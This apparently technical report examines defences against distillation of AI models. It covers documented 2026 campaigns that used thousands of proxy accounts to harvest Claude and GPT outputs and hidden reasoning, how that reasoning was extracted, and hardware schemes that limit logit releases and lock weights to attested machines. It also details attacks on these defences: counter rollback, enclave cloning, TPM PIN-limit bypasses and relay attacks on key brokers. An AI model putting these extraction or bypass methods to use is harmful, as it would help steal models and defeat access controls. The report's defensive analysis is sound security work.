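A limit on each account achieves little by itself. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If Anthropic had capped each account at 100, the same 24,000 accounts could still have collected 2.4 million exchanges. Proxy services, which resell access to customers in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, supply accounts in bulk. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to another pool. Even a perfect count of the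 exchanges on every account would not have shown that one company was behind them.

Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts, because a single request for careful data analysis looks harmless unless hundreds of coordinated accounts are sending tens of thousands of variations of it. Investigators also compared internet addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check most of these attributions, and Anthropic has a stake in them because it used the February findings to argue for chip export controls. China has rejected the accusations, and Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

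Some of the copying did not require an account. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' chats. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations. Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved part of the exchanges. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that copying from purchased logs is hard to stop because the people who held the conversations were legitimate users. Access controls had correctly let them in before the logs were sold.

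How much models gain from training on another model's outputs is uncertain, so the number of exchanges is a much better measure of attempted copying than of its results. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calls the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but says the company cannot quantify them precisely. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are uneven. It says a developer without a training pipeline for some skill can catch up quickly by distilling it, but most distillation is fairly benign work such as cleaning existing data. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers.

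### Hidden reasoning, summaries and what a student learns

The most sought-after output in these campaigns was the model's reasoning, which it writes out before its answer. Providers normally show customers only a summary of this reasoning. Many also send the customer the full reasoning in encrypted form, to be returned with the next request, so that the provider doesn't have to store it. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that an ordinary API customer could recover encrypted reasoning at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they disclosed the flaw to all three.

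OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes other attempts of this kind, which began in the first week of July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity among more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI had shut down by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot. The users active on 24 and 25 July averaged about four requests each over the two days, so even a strict per-user quota would have let nearly all of the requests through.

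Both companies have since reported large improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the measures as tighter control over moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, bans, and usage caps. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The defences also burden honest customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some developers had to rework their software, and that Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests since 24 September. Anthropic does not know how long the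 protections will last.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that automated attempts to recover earlier reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. This is strong evidence that software can protect a privileged output from remote customers.

But these results measure how much hidden reasoning gets out, and a student model may not need that reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier tests stopped after the student was trained on the stolen outputs. A serious competitor would continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. In their experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning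 beat either method alone.

The researchers first tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters the teacher's output so that it makes poor training data. Even its milder forms reduced the teacher's own performance by 10% or 30%, a large loss for a commercial service. The students did worse immediately after distillation, but reinforcement learning almost erased the difference. The researchers then used only the answers and reasoning summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 return to customers. A weak model used these to write approximate reasoning for the student to learn from. After reinforcement learning, the gains were similar to those from attacks that extract the complete hidden reasoning.

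The students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion weights, and the tests were in mathematics, so the result may not carry over to large models or long programming tasks. The experiments also predate OpenAI's November safeguards, but those safeguards do not obviously solve the problem, because it arises from text that the provider still chooses to show. Removing steps from a proof would hinder a mathematician who asked for the proof as much as it would hinder a distiller.

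### The case for ordinary software

A provider worried about remote customers has good reason to spend money on software first. Remote customers cannot restore the provider's database, read the server's memory or attach a debugger, so a correct software counter is enough to hold each account to its quota. Moving the counter into hardware protects it from administrators, but administrators played no part in sending Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. The operators OpenAI caught in July sent requests to try to get the service to reveal its reasoning in its replies. OpenAI says they did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

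A TEE around the gate would not have helped with that. The flaw was in the rules for handling encrypted reasoning, and protected hardware would have run the same rules. Attestation would still have confirmed that the approved software was loaded. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI closed a route that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents, and strengthened the separation between users, organisations and model families. This is close to Das's requirement that a permission work only for its own output and destination, and OpenAI did it by changing its software.

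Detection also depends on information that a gate checking one output at a time does not have, such as whether hundreds of accounts share a payment method. Confidential computing could make detection harder if it hid customers' prompts from the provider. In a separate case of misuse, Anthropic found a reseller platform that used a service with no data retention to conceal what its users were asking.

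Software controls are also easier to change. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider can update a classifier just as quickly. Every update to an attested gate would change its measurement, and each relying party would have to approve the new measurement before trusting the gate again.

The argument is even stronger for ordinary text, because the provider releases it on purpose. Once a customer has a reply, neither software nor hardware can control who trains on it.

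### Partners, insiders and output that should stay inside

The case for software assumes that the attacker is outside the provider's systems, but many models also run on other companies' equipment. Anthropic found fraudulent accounts on third-party cloud platforms as well as on its own API, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI still has to bring partner-hosted deployments up to the same level of protection. If a partner controls the servers, its administrators may be able to restore an old quota, switch off a classifier or save reasoning that customers should never see. The developer can forbid this in a contract, but it needs attestation to verify which gate the partner has loaded before handing over the model's decryption key.

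Hardware would matter most for output that is both valuable and easy to count, such as full logit vectors. As long as no one gets more than 100 of them, the partner cannot find a hidden size of 4,096 by the rank calculation, and a counter that the host's administrator cannot reset would enforce that limit even against the partner's own staff. The case for guarding hidden reasoning this way is less clear. OpenAI considers it especially valuable as training data, but if Javaheri and colleagues are right, a determined competitor can get much of the benefit from summaries and answers.

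A hardware counter protects against some insiders at the provider better than others. It would prevent an employee who can edit the quota database but has no access to the model servers from giving a friend unlimited log-probabilities. An employee who controls a model server might be able to copy full logit vectors from memory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per number, 4,097 of these vectors take up about 820 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. But someone who can read them from memory can probably read the weights there too, and would have no need to calculate one layer from the model's outputs. Protecting the counter while leaving the model in ordinary memory would therefore do little against this person.

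The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe came through customer accounts, proxy services and resold logs. They are good evidence of what remote customers do, but they provide little evidence of how often partners or employees tamper with a gate, because monitoring customer traffic is a poor way to detect such tampering.

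## Release counters that cannot be rolled back

A partner that runs a model on its own servers may be entitled to 100 logit vectors but want 4,097. It can easily return the release counter to an earlier value by restoring an old copy of the release gate's records, whereas breaking the encryption around the gate would be difficult. A trusted execution environment (TEE) alone does not detect the rollback.

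### Why an old copy passes every check

Suppose the gate runs in a TEE and seals its records to the host's disk after each release. The partner's release count is 20 in Monday's sealed file and 100 in Friday's. The administrator stops the gate, replaces Friday's file with Monday's, and starts the gate again. The gate can still unseal the old file because the chip and code have not changed, so it continues counting from 20. Attestation does not detect the rollback because the measurement does not cover the count.

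Sealing does not provide freshness, security researchers' term for assurance that a copy is the latest one. Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues described the same problem for electronic wallets in 2006, in *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM*. A bank can sign the balance stored on a customer's device to prevent forgery, but the customer can still copy a genuine old balance and spend it again in another shop.

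Newer TEEs still have this problem. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues state in *Rollbaccine* that confidential virtual machines do not protect applications against someone who restores an earlier state of the disk. Writing about SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for these machines, uses "rollback" in several senses. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) says that SEV-SNP prevents rollback of memory pages while a machine is running. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that, on the first generation of SEV-SNP chips, defeats AMD's defence against returning the security processor's firmware to an older version. Neither defence covers files on disk. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the design, says that SEV-SNP's guarantees cover only data in memory and registers.

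### A version number that only goes up

A hardware monotonic counter lets the gate recognise an old file. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the basic scheme, which for a release gate would run as follows:

1. Before recording a release, the gate raises the hardware counter from 56 to 57.
2. It writes the number 57 into its records, next to the partner's new count, and seals the file.
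3. When it next starts, it opens the file and compares the number inside with the hardware counter.
4. If both are 57, it continues. If the file contains 12, somebody has supplied an old copy, and the gate refuses to run.

The counter tracks versions of the file, not releases, so one counter can protect a database that holds the budgets of many partners.

A crash between steps 1 and 2 leaves the counter at 57 and the newest file at 56. The gate cannot distinguish this from a rollback by one version. If the gate refuses to run, a power cut locks an honest operator out permanently. If it accepts files that are one version old, the administrator can deliberately cut the power at that point and gain a release each time.

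Saving the file before incrementing the counter avoids the lockout, as long as the gate withholds the response until the increment succeeds. If the gate crashes between the two steps, the old file still matches the counter. But with only a version number to check, the gate cannot tell apart two different files that are both version 57. The administrator could let the gate save a version 57 that charges partner A, crash it before the increment, restart it from version 56, and have it complete a different version 57 that charges partner B. After B receives its response, the administrator could restore the file that charges A, erasing the record of B's charge. One remedy is to store a hash of the records in the protected hardware instead of a number, so that only one version 57 matches.

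Some designs use the counter less often. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a service that manages secrets for programs in TEEs. At startup, PALÆMON requires its database's version number to equal the hardware counter, then increments the counter before accepting any request. The version number therefore stays behind the counter while the service runs, and a clean shutdown makes them equal again. This greatly reduces the number of increments, but after a crash the two numbers still differ, so the startup check prevents the service from starting.

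A simpler choice for a budget of 100 is to let the counter's value be the number of releases. No file then has to agree with the counter, and the partner loses at most the response in progress if the system crashes. However, every budget needs its own counter. Version 1.2 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip in many computers, was required to store only four, and only one of them could be used between reboots. Sarmenta and colleagues proposed arranging many virtual counters in a tree of hashes, so that a single protected value could be used to verify them all.

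### Two copies of the same gate

Even a perfect counter may not stop an administrator who runs two copies of the gate at once. *No Forking Way* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2023) studies this attack on Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program, or enclave. SGX does not limit how many copies of an enclave run on one machine, and all the copies can open the same sealed files. Suppose the administrator starts two copies of the gate when the partner has used 99 of its 100 responses. Both load the current, genuine file. If they read the counter only at startup, each allows one more response, and the partner receives 101.

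Consulting the counter for every release may not help if the gate increments and reads it in separate steps. Briongos and colleagues attacked a version of BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data in the cloud, to which they had added a counter as other researchers had recommended. They started two copies and made both increment the counter before either read it. The counter rose by two, both copies read the same final value, and each sealed different data under that number. If the increment had returned the new value in the same step, the copies would have received different numbers.

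The researchers examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning, including three that were vulnerable even though they already used monotonic counters. The researchers' remedy, CloneBuster, lets an enclave detect copies of itself on the same machine by the traces they leave in the processor's cache. It slowed applications by at most 4%. Fernandez and Brito (2023) instead issue leases that limit how many instances may run. An operator who reports that a gate has a hardware counter should therefore also say what prevents a second gate from using it.

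### Passcode limits that researchers reset

Phones and laptops have used this kind of limit for years. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, so it protects a device only if the device counts wrong guesses and a thief cannot reset the count.

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) reports getting around the iPhone 5c's limit on passcode attempts by copying the contents of the phone's flash memory chip. The parts were cheap and easy to buy. Skorobogatov called it the first public demonstration of the technique on that phone, and judged earlier claims that it was infeasible "ill-advised". The experiment required taking the phone apart, so an attacker would need physical access to it.

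Apple later moved the count to a storage component with "counter lockboxes". Devices first released from autumn 2020 have this component, according to the passage of Apple's security guide quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple's Platform Security Guide Places Greater Emphasis on Vertical Integration*. Each lockbox holds a counter, a maximum number of attempts, a value for checking the passcode, and random data needed to unlock the user's files. A thief who bypasses the counter therefore gains little, because they still lack that data. According to AppleInsider, the change was probably a response to companies that sell phone-unlocking tools.

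The lockbox suggests a stronger design for release control, in which the hardware that keeps the count also holds something the release requires. The count-limited keys that Sarmenta and colleagues proposed work this way, since the TPM would use each key only a set number of times. This design suits a decryption key better than log-probabilities, which are already in the model's memory when the gate starts counting.

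The messaging service Signal faces the same problem on its servers, where users can recover account data with a short PIN. Signal's *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* explains that slowing each guess is not enough if an attacker can guess offline without limit. Signal therefore checks guesses inside enclaves that count them. A later version keeps the count in several enclaves that must agree on every change. Signal has also developed a version that divides the secret among TEEs of different makes, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

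*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on hardware counters, and it is less reassuring. The paper examines the TPMs that limit PIN guesses on Windows computers. Most modern PCs run the TPM as firmware in the processor and store its encrypted state on a separate flash chip. On newer machines, a monotonic counter in the flash chip is supposed to reveal when an old copy of that state has been restored. The researchers defeated this protection on two laptops. AMD's controller sent increment commands without checking that the counter had increased, and Winbond flash chips could leak the key that authenticates the counter. Two AMD desktops without such a counter accepted old copies of the state.

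| Protection | Longest search with the lockout working | Longest search after rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Hello, 4-digit PIN | 69 days | 40 hours |
| BitLocker disk encryption, 6-digit PIN | 19 years | 20 days |

The figures after rollback are extrapolated from demonstrations in which the equipment tried 236 PINs. Every attack needed physical access, and the machines were client PCs, so the results do not show that a server's administrator could do the same remotely. But a relying party told that the count is in a TPM would also need to know where the TPM stores its state and whether anything confirms each increment. Intel's controllers confirm each increment, and the researchers expect that AMD could add the check in firmware. None of the manufacturers had committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

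### What servers offer now

Intel once offered monotonic counters to SGX enclaves, but they were slow and wore out. *CRISP* (2024) gives their lifetime as 1.05 million writes, and published timings range from about 50 to 250 milliseconds per operation. A counter incremented four times a second would last about three days. These limits would hardly matter for a budget of 100 vectors, since all 100 increments would take 25 seconds at that rate. Counting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude one by one would have required 144 counters.

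Servers can no longer rely on Intel's monotonic counters. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* states that Intel removed the supporting services from all Linux platforms, starting with version 2.9 of its developer kit, and that some cloud providers use a TPM for counters instead.

*CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) states that confidential virtual machines, including those built on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, also have no hardware counter of their own for detecting old data. The gate must therefore keep its count, or a hash of its records, somewhere outside the TEE. A TPM in the same server is the nearest place, but *CRISP* says that TPM counters have similar speed and wear problems.

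A group of machines can also store the count together. Briongos and colleagues describe ROTE, in which enclaves on different hosts protect one another's applications against rollback. ROTE needs a trusted administrator during setup, because someone who clones the group at that point can later present different histories to different applications. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, uses a small program in a TEE to maintain a ledger that can only grow, and replicates that program so that the service stays available when some machines fail. An application checks its stored data against the ledger to see whether the data is current. According to Sommer and colleagues, services of this kind take 1 to 76 milliseconds to record each change.

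| Where the count is kept | Speed | Wear | Whom the relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | About 50–250 ms | About 1.05 million writes | Intel; unavailable on Linux servers |
| TPM in the server | Slow, like SGX counters | Limited writes | The TPM's maker, and whoever protects the TPM's stored state |
| Replicated service such as ROTE or Nimble | 1–76 ms | No dedicated counter chip to wear out | Enough of the machines, and whoever set up the group |
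| Model developer's own server | A network round trip | That of an ordinary database | The developer's administrators |

The arrangement in the last row needs no special counter hardware. The partner hosts the model, and the developer keeps the count in an ordinary database at its own site, where the partner's administrator cannot roll it back. The gate on the partner's machine still needs a TEE, or the administrator could skip the request for permission. The arrangement does not protect against the developer's own staff, and the partner loses service whenever the connection fails, but it is probably the cheapest way to protect a small release budget on somebody else's servers.

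### MammothDP and a budget for privacy

The closest working example of a protected release budget comes from medical and financial statistics. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, built a system that trains decision trees on sensitive data inside a TEE. It uses differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that the result depends very little on any one person's record. For two datasets X and X′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results, the method M must satisfy

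Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means strong privacy. Each computation uses up part of an overall budget, and the system should stop when the budget is gone. An administrator who can restore the budget can repeat the same computation with fresh noise and average the answers, which reduces the noise to a tenth after a hundred repetitions.

An earlier system, ElephantDP, computed the answer, saved it with the reduced budget and only then updated its protected record. It controlled the release of answers but not the number of computations. An administrator could measure how long a computation took, stop it before it saved anything, and run it again. In a simplified test by Kirschte and colleagues at ε = 0.1, an observer using only the running time detected the presence of one extra record 29% of the time, with false alarms in 0.2% of cases. If the running time had leaked no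 more than the guarantee allows for the output, the detection rate at that false-alarm rate would also have been about 0.2%, ignoring δ.

MammothDP therefore updates the protected record before it computes. Instead of a counter it stores a chain of hashes covering every input so far:

history_n = hash(history_{n−1} ‖ data_n),

where ‖ means that one item follows the other. A training run has these steps:

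1. The TEE opens its sealed state and checks that the history inside matches the value in the TPM.
2. It seals a copy of the new input, in case of a crash.
3. It adds the input to the chain and writes the new value to the TPM.
4. It trains the model and reduces the budget.
5. It seals the new model, budget and history.

If the machine crashes during training, the sealed state is one step behind the TPM. The TEE can then repeat only the last input, because any other input would produce a different hash. It reuses the same random seed, so the repeated run produces the same noise and the administrator cannot average it out across runs.

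This would also suit logit vectors, because repeating a request after a crash would produce the same vector, apart from small numerical differences, and a duplicate does not increase the rank that reveals the hidden size. The timing result is more of a problem for Das's draft, which lets the model compute a 101st response as long as the gate does not release it. Nobody has shown that timing leaks logits at a useful rate, but an operator worried about its own administrators could count each response against the budget before the model runs.

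Kirschte and colleagues ran MammothDP on an Intel server with TDX and an AMD server with SEV, and implemented the protected record with a TPM 2.0. Rollback protection took 0.5 seconds to set up and 5 seconds per training call, mostly to authenticate the TPM's messages. This delay is acceptable for training and for an occasional privileged response, but much too long for ordinary chat.

These runs are good evidence that the software works on such machines and of how fast it runs. The claim that an administrator cannot refill the budget rests on an informal argument with several assumptions. The TEE must run the code faithfully, attestation must be sound, at least one data owner must be honest, and nobody may alter the TPM's contents except through its normal commands. Werling and colleagues broke this last assumption on client PCs. The AMD server's EPYC 7763 also belongs to the Milan generation,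 on which *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports defeating the firmware protection. The experiments measured speed and checked the code for timing leaks, but did not include attacks on the TPM or the TEE. An administrator can also overwrite the TPM's record under a new password. MammothDP would detect this and stop, so the remaining budget would be lost, not refilled.

### Forty resets or forty-one accounts

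The calculation of a hidden size of 4,096 needs 4,097 logit vectors. With a limit of L vectors and r complete resets, a partner can collect

N = L(1 + r).

For L = 100, 40 resets give 100 × 41 = 4,100 vectors, which is enough. At five minutes each, those resets would take less than three and a half hours. If the administrator's only backup dates from when the count stood at 20, each restoration yields 80 more vectors, and the partner needs 50 restorations. If the counter cannot go down, N stays at 100.

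Forty-one colluding accounts, each with an allowance of 100 vectors, can collect 4,100 vectors without resetting any counter. All 41 counters work correctly and would pass any test of rollback resistance. If the contract renews the allowance every month, a single partner can also reach 4,100 in the 41st month, since each renewal is a reset that the operator has authorised.

The operator has to decide whose releases each counter adds up. A counter for each account is the easiest to build but the weakest against collusion. A counter for each organisation resists collusion better, but it depends on contracts and on investigations like those Anthropic and OpenAI carried out against distillers. A provider with a few known partners can probably manage this, but one that sells to the public will often get it wrong.

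A single counter for the whole model works without the provider knowing who each customer is. With a lifetime limit of 4,000 full vectors, no combination of customers could reach 4,097, but the provider could serve only 40 partners. Even so, someone with 4,000 independent vectors would know that the hidden size is at least 4,000 and could easily guess 4,096. They would also have recovered most of the space spanned by the columns of the output matrix, so a cautious provider would set the limit far lower.

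### One allowance across many accelerators

Batching reduces the delay of updating one shared counter for many chips. CVM-Store, Sommer and colleagues' storage system for confidential virtual machines, groups operations into epochs and reports each epoch to an external counter. The intervals between reports ranged from 1 to 281 milliseconds in their tests. After a crash, the host can return the system to the last reported epoch. This loses at most one epoch of work if the system waits for each report, or two if it keeps working in the meantime.

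A storage user can usually tolerate losing the last quarter of a second of work, but in a release budget the lost work may include the record of a response that has already reached the partner. Suppose a gate releases 100 vectors a second and reports every 281 milliseconds. An administrator who crashes it just before each report erases the record of about 28 releases each time, so 147 crashes would be enough to collect 4,097 unrecorded vectors. To prevent this, the gate can hold each response until its epoch has been reported, or deduct from the budget in advance.

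Das's suggestion to divide the 100 responses among four machines is a form of advance charging. A central counter deducts 25 responses before it allows a machine to release them. The machine can then keep its remaining allowance only in the TEE's protected memory, so there is no file on disk to roll back. If the machine crashes after 10 releases, the other 15 are lost, so the partner receives fewer than 100 responses but never more.

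The administrator might still record the message that granted the 25 responses and replay it after a restart. CVM-Store's method of supplying keys would prevent this. The virtual machine creates a new key pair each time it starts, and its owner encrypts secrets to the new public key after checking the attestation. A grant encrypted in the same way would be unreadable after a restart. The central counter must also give each running copy of the gate its own allotment, or clones could share one grant.

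Cloud companies move virtual machines and enclaves between servers, but counters held in a server's own hardware stay behind. If the destination's counter starts at zero, the move resets the budget. TALOS, a system described in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), carries over the old value as an offset and adds it to the new machine's counter. If the destination does not load the offset correctly, the process stops.

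Dividing 100 responses among 1,000 chips would leave most of them with nothing, so the operator would have to send each partner's requests to a few machines. Larger allotments mean fewer messages to the central counter but more waste after a crash. The operator may not need allotments for full logit vectors, because even at 76 milliseconds per update, recording all 100 releases separately would add less than eight seconds over the life of the budget. Advance charging becomes worthwhile when the gate must count something far more frequent, such as every token of every reply.

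## Encrypted weights that unlock only on approved machines

When a developer's model runs on someone else's servers, those servers hold the weights as well as the release counter. A hospital or government department may require this to keep its records on its own equipment. Attestation-gated key release lets the developer ship encrypted weights and withhold the decryption key until the receiving machine passes attestation.

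Ordinary software can also release keys under a policy. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's blog post, describes the usual method in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. A program identifies itself with an account, and a secrets broker returns whatever secrets the policy allows for that account. The broker relies on Kubernetes' control plane, the software that manages the machines. That is reasonable when the model's owner manages them, but if the customer does, its administrator could probably give the real program's account to a program that copies the weights.

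### From challenge to sealed key

In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing for AI, published an open specification, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which has not reached version 1.0. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains how WCM works in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Most confidential AI products protect a customer's data, but WCM "protects the model from the customer", as Siddique says in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

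The manifest is a file that identifies one set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the measurements of approved serving programs and the kinds of hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. Suppose a partner has received the encrypted weights and starts its server. The exchange then runs as follows:

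1. The serving program starts inside a TEE and asks the key broker for a challenge. The broker replies with a nonce.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of transport keys. The private key stays inside the TEE.
3. The processor signs evidence that covers the challenge, the program's measurement and the public transport key. If the manifest requires a protected GPU (the chip that runs the model), the GPU supplies signed evidence for the same launch.
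4. The broker checks the manifest, the certificates, the signatures and the freshness of the challenge. It also checks that the measurement is on the approved list and that nobody has revoked the credentials.
5. If every check succeeds, the broker encrypts the model key with the public transport key and sends the result. Otherwise it sends no key.
6. The program opens the sealed key with its private transport key, decrypts the weights and begins to answer requests.

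In simplified notation, the third and fifth steps are

evidence = Sign(chip's key; measurement, challenge, transport public key)

sealed key = Encrypt(transport public key; model key).

The transport key defeats relay attacks. The partner's administrator might have two machines, one running the approved program and another running a program that saves the weights to disk. The second machine could request a challenge, pass it to the first, and forward the valid evidence that the first returns to the broker. Without the transport key, the broker's reply would give the second machine the model key. The broker prevents this by encrypting the model key to the transport key inside the evidence, so that only the first machine can decrypt it.

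GPU evidence addresses a different risk, which is that an approved program could decrypt the weights properly and then send them to a GPU whose protections are off. The processor's evidence alone might not reveal this, so a builder whose manifest does not require GPU evidence is trusting the partner to have set up the GPU correctly.

The broker also has to be set up in advance to accept only the agreed manifest. Otherwise the administrator could write a new manifest that approves the copying program, sign it with new keys and submit it, and all its signatures would be valid. In OPAQUE's example, the broker stores the agreed manifest's identity before any request arrives.

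### A demonstration in one Python process

Anyone can try OPAQUE's public example, but it runs without protected hardware. A single ordinary Python process acts as both the broker and the protected program. It creates a manifest, signs it with the builder's and custodian's keys, and makes two requests. The broker releases a key for the first request, which supplies the approved measurement, and refuses the second because its measurement is not on the list. Siddique ran the example with version 0.28.2 of the software kit and got these results.

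The example does not modify or measure any serving program. It builds synthetic evidence around whatever measurement it receives, so a malicious program that reported the approved value would also have received the key. Real hardware is supposed to prevent a program from reporting a false measurement. The example uses a placeholder key, loads no weights, and does not show the sealed delivery in the fifth step.

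OPAQUE also publishes a suite of 91 checks, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The checks cover manifest signatures, release decisions, custody while the model runs, and models derived from the original. They use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Siddique calls the run a self-test of the reference code, not an independent certification. The suite is probably most useful to other companies that write their own brokers and want to check whether they follow the same rules.

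OPAQUE says it has carried out the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. If so, the code can handle genuine evidence from three manufacturers' chips, which the public example cannot show. The company also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps customers check that the distributed kit matches its source code, but it is not evidence that the source code is free of flaws.

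| Claim | Public example and 91 checks | Hardware runs that OPAQUE reports |
|---|---|---|
| The broker's code follows the manifest | Good evidence | Some evidence |
| The code can verify real chips and deliver a sealed key | No evidence | Good evidence, if the account is accurate |
| A program erases its key when its authorisation ends | Tests of the logic only | None reported |
| A hostile administrator cannot get the weights | No evidence | No evidence |

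The last row matters most to a developer who does not trust the host. A successful exchange between cooperating machines shows that the key arrives, but testing the protection would mean giving an expert full control of the host and asking them to take the weights. Research on defences often has a similar weakness. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI services and found that researchers evaluated defences on production services at less than half the rate at which they evaluated attacks on them.

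A broker also cannot tell whether evidence comes from a genuine chip or from an attacker who signs it with a key extracted from one, and testing the broker's own logic cannot fix this. OPAQUE points to research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

### The inference service in Anthropic's design

The design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic places a similar key exchange inside a larger system. It is a reference design, so it explains how the parts should fit together but does not report a working deployment or test results. The model owner, the owner of the input data, and the host that runs the machines each treat the other two as possible attackers. The design can hide the weights, the input data, or both from the host, but protecting one does not automatically protect the other.

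In the guide's design, one program on the host runs inside the TEE and several run outside it. A loader outside the TEE starts the protected program, fetches the encrypted weights from storage and relays messages to and from the protected program. The protected program has no other connection to the outside world, so it encrypts the messages it exchanges with the key service because they pass through machines that the attacker may control.

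The program inside the TEE does not need to be secret. It loads and runs whatever model it receives, and anyone can inspect its code. The model's owner must not hide a key in it, because an attacker could find the key by studying the program's files. A general program can also serve many models and may seldom need to change, so the key service has fewer measurements to approve.

The guide recommends envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never has to leave the key service, encrypts the data key. The protected program sends the service the encrypted data key, its attestation and a temporary public key. The service checks the attestation, decrypts the data key, re-encrypts it with the temporary public key and returns it.

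Once the weights are inside the TEE, they still have to reach the AI chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to arrange this:

- The chip has a TEE of its own and receives the key directly. The main processor only passes encrypted data along, so the programs on it need no TEE.
- The processor and the chip each have a TEE. The processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the chip and sends them across.
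- The chip has no TEE, and the system gives the processor's TEE exclusive access to it. The weights travel to the chip unencrypted, and the guide warns that this arrangement is "not airtight".

Corvex (2026), a company that rents out AI computing, announced early availability of its Secure Model Weights product in March. The company says the product decrypts weights only inside the GPU and never places them in the server's main memory. If so, an attacker who broke into the processor's TEE would have less to steal.

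### Where to keep the model key

The owner must first encrypt the model and decide who will run the key service, a stage the guide calls model provisioning. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, since some of these services can already require attestation. However, that requirement is set in a policy that someone with enough authority can edit. In the guide's example, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, grants themselves permission to use the key, and decrypts the weights without having to attack a TEE.

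The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine. This stops an intruder in the cloud account from changing the policy, but the owner has to write software that guards keys and validates attestations correctly, which is difficult. If that software accepted an attestation with an invalid signature, a malicious program could pass as the approved one. The owner can also generate and keep the key inside the same TEE as the model. The key then never leaves protected memory, but some TEEs have no persistent storage, so the machine may have to stay on permanently to avoid losing the key.

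When a model runs on a partner's servers, the best place for the key service is probably the developer's own machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the guarantee breaks if anyone other than the model's owner controls the key service and only software policies protect it. WCM's custodian could be a separate company, but then the developer has to trust that company as well as the chips. A developer that already keeps the partner's release count on its own server could run the key service there too.

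The guide also suggests recording every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to unlock the weights. While the service is disconnected, an attacker with a stolen administrator password cannot log in to it.

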